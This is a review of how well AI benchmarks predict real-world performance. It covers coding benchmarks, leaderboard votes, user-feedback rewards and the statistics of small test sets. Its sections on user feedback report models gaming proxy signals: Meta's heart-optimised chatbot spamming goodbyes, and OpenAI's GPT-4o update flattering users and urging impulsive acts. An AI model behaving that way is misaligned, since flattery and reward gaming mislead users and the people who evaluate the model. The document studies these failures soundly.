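In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used test data that differed more from the original. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data like its training data and on data from elsewhere. They plotted the two scores against each other on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, then fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the second score that the line accounts for.

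| First test | Second test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | New ImageNet photographs from Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, models that began with ImageNet training | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
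| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Benchmark scores did not predict performance in use for one medical task, finding tumours in images of tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from hospitals like those in the training data, accuracy on images from another hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%.

Miller and colleagues also followed individual models, which makes their study more relevant to fine-tuning than most. They tested networks after every pass through the training data, and both scores rose together along the same line. Training on more or fewer examples also moved models along the line.

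But the training examples all came from the same source as the first test. Training on data from another source sometimes moved models to a different line, as ImageNet training did for the wildlife cameras. The paper also cites concurrent work in which pretrained models became more accurate on the first test during fine-tuning but lost some of their advantage on other data over models with the same first-test score.

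### When the line should break

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why such lines appear. Imagine two classes of points in a space with d dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. In the new data, the centres move to αμ + βΔ and its opposite, where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. A classifier divides the space with a flat boundary. If it was chosen without any information about Δ, then very probably

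Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with an old accuracy of 90% gets about 81.5% on the new data, and one with 95% gets about 87.5%. The error in this approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to whatever direction a classifier relies on, so the shift favours no classifier over another.

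The argument fails if the training data contain information about Δ. Miller and colleagues note that a model pretrained on such data could score above the line. Developers fine-tune on authentic material to teach a model what is different about the intended use. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a model fine-tuned on Jinghpaw stories to stay on a line drawn through models trained in other ways.

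### Choosing a model to fine-tune

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, asked whether ImageNet scores help people choose a model for practical work. They took 19 models with ImageNet accuracies between 57% and 83%, and trained each on six tasks that specialists had set up for real applications. They searched for good training settings for each model, so that a poor result would not simply reflect poor tuning. These are the results among models with ImageNet accuracy above 70%:

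| Task | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy | Gain per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying animals in wildlife photographs | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Classifying proteins in images of cells | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Detecting skin cancer | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosing disease in cassava leaves | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Classifying satellite images | 0.05 | 0.00 |

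Models that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored about three points higher on the protein task, one point higher on wildlife and at most half a point higher on the other four. The trends looked much stronger across all 19 models because the oldest models did badly at everything. Comparing only similar models usually weakens a correlation, but doing so would not by itself flatten the slope, so the benefit of a better ImageNet model seems to have levelled off.

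On the eye-disease task, better data and training still raised scores after better ImageNet models had stopped helping, so the models had not reached the limit of what was possible. Varying the colours and geometry of the training images more widely added about 0.03 to a score with a maximum of 1. With this change, larger images and extra data, ResNet-50 reached 0.896, while ResNet-152, a deeper network that does better on ImageNet, reached 0.890. The winning entry in the original competition scored 0.936.

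These findings are compatible with the straight lines in the earlier study. Miller and colleagues mostly tested models on new data without training them on it, and the categories stayed the same. Fang and colleagues trained every model on thousands of examples of the new task, which may have made up for much of the difference between the starting models. Their approach is closer to what developers do when they fine-tune a model, so their results suggest that a few benchmark points are a poor reason to prefer one starting model over another.

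### Coding benchmarks and what users ask for

Programming currently has the most evidence. SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from bug reports and feature requests in open-source software projects. A model receives a report or request, along with the code as it was before anyone addressed it, and passes if its changes satisfy tests that it cannot see. In actual use, people describe problems less carefully, and a person decides whether to accept the result.

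In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) compared benchmark task descriptions with 718 requests that programmers had typed to coding models. Of the real requests, 88% stated the problem with little or no other information, versus 7% of SWE-bench tasks. The team then used a language model to shorten and reword the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, leaving the code and tests unchanged. Seven models each attempted both versions three times.

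| Model | Original tasks solved | Realistic tasks solved | Rank, original → realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | 2 → 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | 3 → 4 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | 4 → 2 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | 5 → 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | 6 → 6 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | 7 → 7 |

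Every model scored lower on the realistic tasks, by 6.4 points on average. But the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.98, and 19 of the 21 pairs of models stayed in the same order. In the other two pairs, MiMo V2.5 Pro overtook a model that had led it by about a point or less. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus, but the scores in their table imply a shift of only 1.5 points. The change in rank still matters to anyone paying to use the models, because Qwen3.7 Plus cost about two and a half times as much per task.

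The team also tested four of the models with one piece of information removed at a time. Leaving out the program's intended behaviour lowered success on bug fixes by 8.0 points, while casual wording alone made no significant difference. Most of the drop therefore came from missing information, which would also make the bugs harder for a human programmer to fix. The strongest current models were not among the seven, and none of the models could ask the user a question.

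### Whether anyone would accept the code

RealSWE still used the benchmark's automatic tests to decide what counted as a solution. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether maintainers would accept changes that pass such tests. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program, and merging it into main means adopting it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes by five models from 2024 and 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

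Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had adopted. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore treated 68% acceptance as a score of 100%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower than on the automatic tests, and the projects would not have adopted about half of the changes that passed the tests.

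Some of the rejected changes failed to fix the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR points out that the models, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and that better instructions might have prevented many rejections.

Comparing individual models is more useful here than looking at the average gap. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the reviewers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the additional solutions that passed were poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly in code quality. A developer who looked only at test results would have overestimated the first improvement and underestimated the second. GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, but its code was clearly worse.

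METR doesn't conclude that people should stop using benchmarks to compare models. Its study covered only five models and one benchmark, too few to show how well test scores predict acceptance in general. METR also found weak signs that acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but these mostly disappeared when it included only models that had been the best of their time.

### A benchmark near its ceiling

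A benchmark that separates weak models from strong ones may not separate the strongest from each other. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) argues that this is true of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI helped create. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to do the same.

Its engineers had audited 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks. One task's tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the task description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. A model that solved none of the flawed tasks and all the others would score roughly 84% on the full benchmark, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%.

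OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions from memory. Such recall helps most on the flawed tasks, where a model can pass only by guessing or remembering an unstated requirement. So near the ceiling, a higher score may mean that a model saw more of the benchmark in training. Fine-tuning could then lower the score just by making the model forget some of those details.

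OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that accepted incomplete solutions.

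Even so, most of that rise must be real. If 70% of the tasks are sound, the early leader could have solved at most 33% of the sound ones, and only if it failed every broken one. The later leader must have solved at least 72% of them, even if it passed every broken one. Broken tasks can't explain that gap, but they could easily determine which of two models with scores of 78% and 80% ranks first.

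### Office tasks and user preferences

Broad academic benchmarks predict performance in general office work fairly well. *TRUEBench* (Park, Song and colleagues, 2025) has 1,329 test items based on how people used an assistant at Samsung. They cover 12 languages and tasks such as summarising, translating and analysing data. Each item has a checklist of requirements, including some that a user would expect without stating them, and a model must meet every requirement to pass the item. Another language model marks the responses.

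Across 31 models, results on the office tasks correlated with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the academic test MMLU (R² = 0.831), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions (R² = 0.727). These are close relationships for tests with such different content. But predicting the office-task results from MMLU-Pro scores still leaves a typical error of 41% of the spread among the models (√(1 − 0.831)). Microsoft's Phi-4 ranked 13th on MMLU-Pro and 8th on GPQA Diamond, but 24th on the office tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked 16th on MMLU-Pro and 19th on GPQA Diamond, but 9th on the office tasks.

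Benchmarks that are less like everyday use may be worse at predicting performance in use. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) plots scores on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, against people's votes in blind comparisons of chatbot answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not reliably win more votes. However, the paper gives no figure for the correlation, and such votes are an imperfect standard.

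A benchmark that predicts poorly may still contain questions that predict well. Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, tried to find them using published results for 4,576 models on about 21,000 questions. An ordinary benchmark score counts every question equally. They instead gave each question a weight w and added up the weights of the questions a model got right. For every pair in which users should prefer model i to model j, training reduced

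log(1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the two weighted scores. Suppose the preferred model answers only question 1 correctly and its rival answers only question 2. With equal weights they tie, and the loss is 0.69. Raising the first weight to 1.5 and lowering the second to 0.5 puts the preferred model one point ahead and cuts the loss to 0.31.

The team learned the question weights from smaller models and tested them on models with at least 70 billion parameters. The table shows how well each score reproduced two rankings of these models by helpfulness. A correlation of 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

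| Scoring method | Correlation with first ranking | Correlation with second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| All questions count equally | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| The single best-matching task | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| Learned question weights | 0.71 | 0.33 |

The benchmark contained the information needed to predict the first ranking, but averaging all the questions hid it. In the second case, choosing one relevant task worked almost as well as learning thousands of weights. The rankings came from reward models, not people, so it is uncertain how well the learned weights would predict users' preferences.

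The equal-weight correlation of 0.15 is much weaker than the relationships for office tasks. One reason may be that Gutierrez and colleagues compared only large models here, whereas the 31 models in the office study varied more in ability. The standards also differ, and a helpful tone could raise a reward model's score without satisfying a checklist.

Reweighting would be hard to apply to Jinghpaw. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well, and it requires knowing beforehand which models users prefer. As few as 20 models were enough when the team picked the best group afterwards, but they found no way to identify such a group in advance. Weights learned from models trained in more ordinary ways also might not work for a model fine-tuned on unusual data.

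### Paid work

If benchmark gains had reflected little real improvement, performance on paid work should have stayed low while scores climbed. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is designed to measure that performance directly. According to Epoch AI's page on the index, it consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. Human evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and count the project as automated if the agent's work is at least as good. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, reports 94.4% agreement among evaluators, with three judging each project.

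In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of 240. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement reported a score of 41.3% for the new model, or about 99 projects. The other models Anthropic listed scored between 18% and 21%.

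Performance on paid work rose greatly while benchmark scores were also rising fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* notes that the mid-2026 models also had better supporting software, so the models themselves don't account for all of the improvement. But clients care about the finished project, regardless of how much the software contributed.

The first results also show that the level of a benchmark score can be misleading. In late 2025, the best models passed well over half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but completed one freelance project in forty, so nobody could have worked out the second figure from the first. Scores on the two tests then rose together, but almost every measure of AI has risen since 2025, so the shared rise can't show which benchmarks track paid work best.

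### From many models to one

These studies support using a benchmark to make a rough choice among models that differ widely, but not putting much weight on a lead of one or two points, especially near the top of an old benchmark or between models that the developer will fine-tune anyway. They also give no general rule for converting a benchmark score into a success rate in use.

Whether a change in a single model's benchmark score predicts a change in its performance in use depends on how its training changed. If a developer trains for longer on the same kind of data, the experiments by Miller and colleagues suggest that the two will usually move together, so a model whose benchmark score falls would probably perform worse in use too. If the developer switches to a small body of data from the intended use, this relationship may no longer hold.

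In the Jinghpaw experiment, versions with higher FLORES+ scores tended to have lower dialogue scores. Across the original and its four fine-tuned versions, the correlation between the two scores was −0.92 into English and −0.85 into Jinghpaw for the smaller model, and −0.34 and −0.99 for the larger one. With only five versions of each model, the exact figures mean little, but all four are negative. Choosing by FLORES+ score would have meant picking the original every time, even though it had the lowest dialogue score.

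The fall on FLORES+ could still matter. A correlation across models, whether high or low, can't prove whether fine-tuning made this particular model worse in use. The correlation matters only when a benchmark is used to predict performance on a different kind of task. If Jinghpaw speakers want to translate news and travel articles, FLORES+ tests much the same task directly, and its faulty references are a better reason to doubt the score than a weak correlation with dialogues.

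## Whether realistic tests and user ratings are better measures

A test can use authentic material and still be a poor measure. The dialogue test that favoured the fine-tuned Jinghpaw models is also a proxy. Its 222 sentences come from one linguist's reader, and someone who needs to translate a letter from a clinic may learn little from its results.

Two properties from psychological testing help to judge a measure. Content validity is how fully a test covers the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. Predictive validity is how well a test's scores forecast later performance.

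### Covering the use and forecasting the outcome

A test can resemble real use without predicting how well models perform in it, and vice versa. Some medical benchmarks use questions from licensing exams, which typically set out the patient's symptoms and test results in a tidy paragraph. Patients who consult a chatbot have to decide which symptoms to mention, and the best reply may be a further question, so the exam leaves out much of what happens in a real consultation. Its scores might still predict which model gives better advice, but someone would have to check them against real consultations. In a 2025 position paper, *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Ahmed Alaa and colleagues called for more attention to these issues.

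A set of real questions from patients would be a good sample of what patients ask. But if a program scored the answers by how closely they matched one doctor's wording, the scores might predict very little about how well the model would answer patients in practice.

To represent a particular use of a model, test makers have to list the kinds of request people make, estimate how common each kind is, and draw items at random from each. Of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, only 17.1% drew any items at random, while 12.3% used only data that was easy to get and another 27.0% used some. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, which is roughly the minimum needed to support a claim of predictive validity.

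If one domain stands in for all use, the wrong model can win. In this invented example, 20% of what people translate is stories, 30% is health advice and 50% is news:

| | Stories | Health advice | News | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 50 | 53 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 60 | 62 |

A test made only of stories puts model A ten points ahead, but model B is nine points better for these users.

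The way people use models also changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that across 19 open models and 12 benchmarks, recent results predicted near-future performance better than older ones did. A realistic test set therefore needs new items, which makes it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

### Sampling error in small tests

Authentic material is scarce and expensive to check, so realistic test sets are often small. If a model gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of its score is

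√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. When two models take the same test, only the items on which they differ affect the comparison. If the fine-tuned model alone gets a share a of the items right, and the original alone gets a share b right, the gain is a − b and its standard error is

√((a + b − (a − b)²) / n)

The table assumes an original model that scores 70% and a fine-tuned version that wins another 10% of the items but loses 5%.

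| Test items | Margin on the original's score | Margin on the five-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±12.7 | ±10.6 |
| 100 | ±9.0 | ±7.5 |
| 222 | ±6.0 | ±5.1 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | ±2.4 |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 | ±0.8 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. With 222 items, a five-point gain is only just compatible with no gain. BLEU scores also get noisier as a test shrinks, although these formulas don't apply to them directly because BLEU isn't a share of correct items.

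The margins of error are too small if the test includes several sentences from the same conversation, because those sentences tend to be easy or hard together. If n sentences come in groups of m, with a correlation of r within each group, the test gives about as much precision as n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent sentences. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 222 sentences are equivalent to about 117 independent ones. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

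Adding test items doesn't remove the advantage a model gets when the test shares a source with its training data. For example, if having the same storytellers in both adds four points to the model's gain, including more of their sentences in the test won't remove those points.

Disagreement among annotators can hide a real improvement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta developed models that play characters in social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three annotators each chose the more engaging of two replies, and the team trained a model to predict their choices. When the team scored the model against one annotator's choice, picked at random, its accuracy was 59.0% both before and after training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, it rose from 66.8% to 70.9%. The first test alone would have suggested that the training had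 no effect. But the second test leaves out every pair on which the annotators disagreed, and such pairs may be common in real use.

### What users' reactions leave out

Ratings from the people who use a model avoid some of these problems. Their requests are real, there can be millions of them, and there is no stored reference to be wrong. But most users never rate anything. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that positive feedback appears only when a user both likes an answer and acts on that feeling, for instance by pressing a button. So

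P(positive feedback) = P(likes the answer) × P(acts, given that they like it)

Suppose 90% of users like a plain answer and 1% of those who like it give it positive feedback, while 60% like a cheerful answer and 3% of those who like it give it positive feedback. The cheerful answer then gets positive feedback from 1.8% of users and the plain one from 0.9%, even though more people liked the plain one.

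Meta trained a model on this kind of signal. Users of its chatbot could put a heart on a reply, and did so for about one message in a thousand, often as a friendly way to end a conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict the hearts. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train versions of a Llama model, and tested each version on at least a million live prompts.

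| Weight on the heart score | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart. With the highest weight on hearts, the model sometimes said goodbye in reply after reply. Both versions trained for hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and safety scores also fell. The helpfulness score is another reward model's estimate, based on expert annotators' preferences, so it isn't a direct measure of usefulness either.

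Before anyone optimised for it, the heart score was an excellent predictor of real hearts. Across ten models that Meta had not trained to earn hearts, its correlation with the rate of real hearts was 0.95. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also slightly more likely to be active the following week. After the training, the score still roughly predicted which version would earn more hearts, but as Goodhart's law would suggest, a heart now indicated less about the answer's quality in other respects.

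Measuring rare reactions also requires very large samples. A million prompts produced about 1,000 hearts for the baseline and 1,097 for the version with the lower weight, a 9.7% gain with a 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar failure on a much larger scale in April 2025, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing a GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

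The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. But the update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI described its assessment as early. It is therefore unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The new version generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test sets, and a small group of users seemed to like it in a live trial. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. None of the tests required for release measured flattery. OpenAI's account gives no figures from the trial.

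An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job can rate the reply at once, but may not find out for months whether the advice was good. More ratings of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the outcome hadn't happened yet when users gave them.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

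Public votes can rank models from many companies. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. By May 2025 the site had collected over three million votes on more than 400 models, according to LMArena. The site gives each model a strength π so that model i beats model j with a probability of about π_i / (π_i + π_j), then converts the strengths into scores. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

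In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on LMArena's leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* describes its answers as longer and more expressive than those of the version Meta released to the public. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the public version ranked 32nd. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences.

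The experimental version's rank may well have accurately reflected voters' preferences, but it did not apply to the model people could download. The votes also cannot show how much of the thirty-place gap came from style and how much from better answers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Companies could test several versions and publish only the best score, which favours lucky versions as well as good ones. To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. Several members of the team work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

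LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margin of error, about 20 points either way. That is true, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The dispute is over the size of that benefit. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from twenty versions in another. LMArena replies that the simulation's spread of scores was arbitrary. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. An 11-point lead is small, equivalent to winning 51.6% of votes, but it could move a model past a few close rivals.

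Companies also receive the requests that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%. Such data is useful practice, because 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, the team fine-tuned three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, with different shares of Arena conversations:

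| Share of Arena data | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

ArenaHard consists of 500 difficult requests from the site, and a language model judges the answers. LMArena therefore denies that the experiment shows what would happen with real voters. Singh and colleagues interpret the result as overfitting, since the gain did not carry over to MMLU, the academic knowledge test. But the losses on MMLU were small, and smaller with 70% Arena data than with 30%, so they are weak evidence that the Arena data harmed the model. Better answers to real users' requests also have some value.

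How useful the votes are depends on whether the site's visitors resemble other users. Singh and colleagues think developers are over-represented, and note that the site limits requests to 12,000 characters. One sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. So even millions of votes can have poor content validity for a company whose customers mainly want summaries of long contracts.

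### Training on real conversations

Meta's social chat models are a larger example of gains with users alongside losses on benchmarks. Nie and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights and built 15 versions, using conversations with testers and later with the public. They report benchmark scores for the seventh version, which was lower than the original on all eight tests in their comparison. These are five of them:

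| Benchmark | Original Llama | Seventh version |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 83.6 | 79.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 68.0 | 50.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 80.5 | 77.4 |
| MBPP (programming) | 86.0 | 66.6 |

The scores fell even though the team mixed in Llama's own fine-tuning data to prevent a drop. But annotators preferred the seventh version's replies to GPT-4o's 46.2% of the time, up from 37.4% for the third version.

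The largest gains with users came after the public launch, when the team compared each of eight new versions with the current one in a week-long randomised trial. Seven raised engagement, with increases of up to 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and up to 19.4% in how much they used them. The benchmark comparison covers only a version from before the launch, so the study doesn't show how much the changes behind those later gains lowered benchmark performance.

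Engagement is another proxy. The measure of how much people used the characters leaves out anyone who didn't use them. If three people send 1, 1 and 10 messages, the average is 4, but if the first two stop using the characters, it rises to 10. The measure of regular use guards against this problem. Neither measure can distinguish a good conversation from a flattering one that keeps a lonely person typing.

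A reward model trained on user conversations rated the twelfth version's replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but one trained on internal conversations rated them higher only 43.7% of the time. In the live trial, use fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a predicted win rate above 65% as a warning, and relies mainly on trained annotators because users' reactions are noisy.

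User conversations can also teach a model without any ratings. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used people's follow-up messages from 14,000 real conversations. Their method is a form of self-distillation in which the copy of the model that guides the training is given the follow-up message instead of a reference answer. The message might be a complaint from a user who asked for a yes or no and got a full sentence. The model Qwen3-8B improved on all five tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on an automatic test of which answers people would prefer, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on hard mathematics and programming requests.

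Ordinary fine-tuning on the chatbot answers in the same real conversations gave much worse results. It harmed Qwen3-4B on both the preference test and the benchmark, cutting its preference score to 18.9 and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. Some of the answers came from older, weaker models, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

### Ratings combined with other evidence

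User ratings still have some value despite these failures. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. After the GPT-4o episode, it decided that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even if a live trial looked good. It also added tests for flattery and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. Han, Chen and colleagues likewise recommend using the heart score only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

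Expert review can also miss problems. OpenAI's testers noticed a change in tone but didn't identify it as flattery. Measured outcomes can provide a check that depends less on anyone's impression. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a language model that reordered property listings. Clicks rose, and people scheduled 4.8% more visits. The extra clicks might only mean that the listings looked more tempting, but a visit takes much more effort, even though it doesn't always lead to a sale.

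A realistic test can also correctly predict a change in a model's behavior without predicting its practical effect. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports on a customer-service assistant whose new version offered to connect people with a human agent less often when tested on recorded conversations. A live trial with about 2,700 users confirmed the drop, from 9.56% to 2.49% of replies. But the rate at which conversations actually went to a human barely moved, from 8.56% to 8.20%, so the change would have reduced the human agents' work very little.

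Predictive validity is therefore always relative to a particular outcome, and developers can measure it. Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose judging AI agents by how well their ranking on one set of tasks matches their ranking on tasks outside it. With n agents and a difference of d places for each, the usual rank correlation is

1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

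If five agents keep their order except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two, the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

A correlation between rankings doesn't show whether a change to one model will help its users. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) sets a stricter condition for replacing a live trial with a test. For past changes comparable to the new one, gains and losses on the test must have predicted those in live use. In the paper's example, which uses data from the media site Upworthy, the test score could be measured precisely but was only weakly related to the live outcome, so the proposed rule approved no changes.

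A company that runs a trial for every update can build such a record. For Jinghpaw, nobody has compared changes in the dialogue score or the FLORES+ score with changes in how well the translations served the people who needed them.

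## Tests that show which score to trust

A developer who fine-tunes a model once, as the Jinghpaw team did, has no record of live trials and needs another way to find out why two scores conflict. Six checks can help. They are ordered roughly from least to most work, and a clear early result can make the later ones unnecessary.

### 1. Rule out chance

Both changes have to be real before they need explaining. The standard check is a paired bootstrap, which estimates how much the gap between two models depends on which sentences happened to be in the test. For the 222 Jinghpaw dialogue sentences, it would work like this:

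1. A program draws 222 sentences at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw. Some sentences therefore appear several times and others not at all.
2. It scores both models on this same set of sentences and subtracts one BLEU score from the other.
3. It repeats this 1,000 times, sorts the differences, and discards the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. The rest give a 95% interval for the gain.

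The method works for BLEU, even though BLEU isn't a share of correct items, because the program recalculates the whole score for each draw. Scoring both models on the same sentences also removes much of the noise from the comparison, since a draw with many hard sentences lowers both scores.

If the interval for the benchmark drop includes zero, there may be no drop to explain. If the drop is clear but the interval for the realistic gain includes zero, the training may only have harmed the model, which favours the view that the model has lost something. Which score to trust is in dispute only when both intervals exclude zero.

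Drawing sentences one by one makes the interval too narrow when several come from the same conversation or article. The usual remedy is to draw whole groups. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) had some results from pairs of training runs on the same data, so it also used a bootstrap that drew whole datasets instead of single results. For Jinghpaw, the program should draw whole conversations and whole FLORES+ articles.

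A bootstrap doesn't measure how much the result depends on randomness in training. Shuffling the training examples differently would produce a slightly different model, so it is worth training at least three copies, each with a different shuffle. Chance probably doesn't explain the overall Jinghpaw pattern, but it could easily explain the differences between the fine-tuned models.

### 2. Have experts judge the references again

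The annotator who checked the Jinghpaw references accepted one sentence in 50. To see how much that figure could owe to luck, let q be the share of correct sentences in the whole set. The upper limit of a 95% interval is the value of q at which a sample of 50 would contain one correct sentence or none only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − q)^50 + 50q(1 − q)^49 = 0.025

Solving gives an upper limit of 10.6%. A similar calculation gives a lower limit of 0.05%, so the interval runs from about 0 to 11%. The simpler square-root formula for margins of error fails here because it would give an interval from −2% to 6%.

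The calculation assumes that the 50 Jinghpaw sentences are independent, but they came from about fourteen articles. If they carry as much information as 40 independent sentences, the upper limit rises to about 13%, which would still be very poor. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) warns that its own intervals also assume independence, although its 40 rated answers came from only eight task templates.

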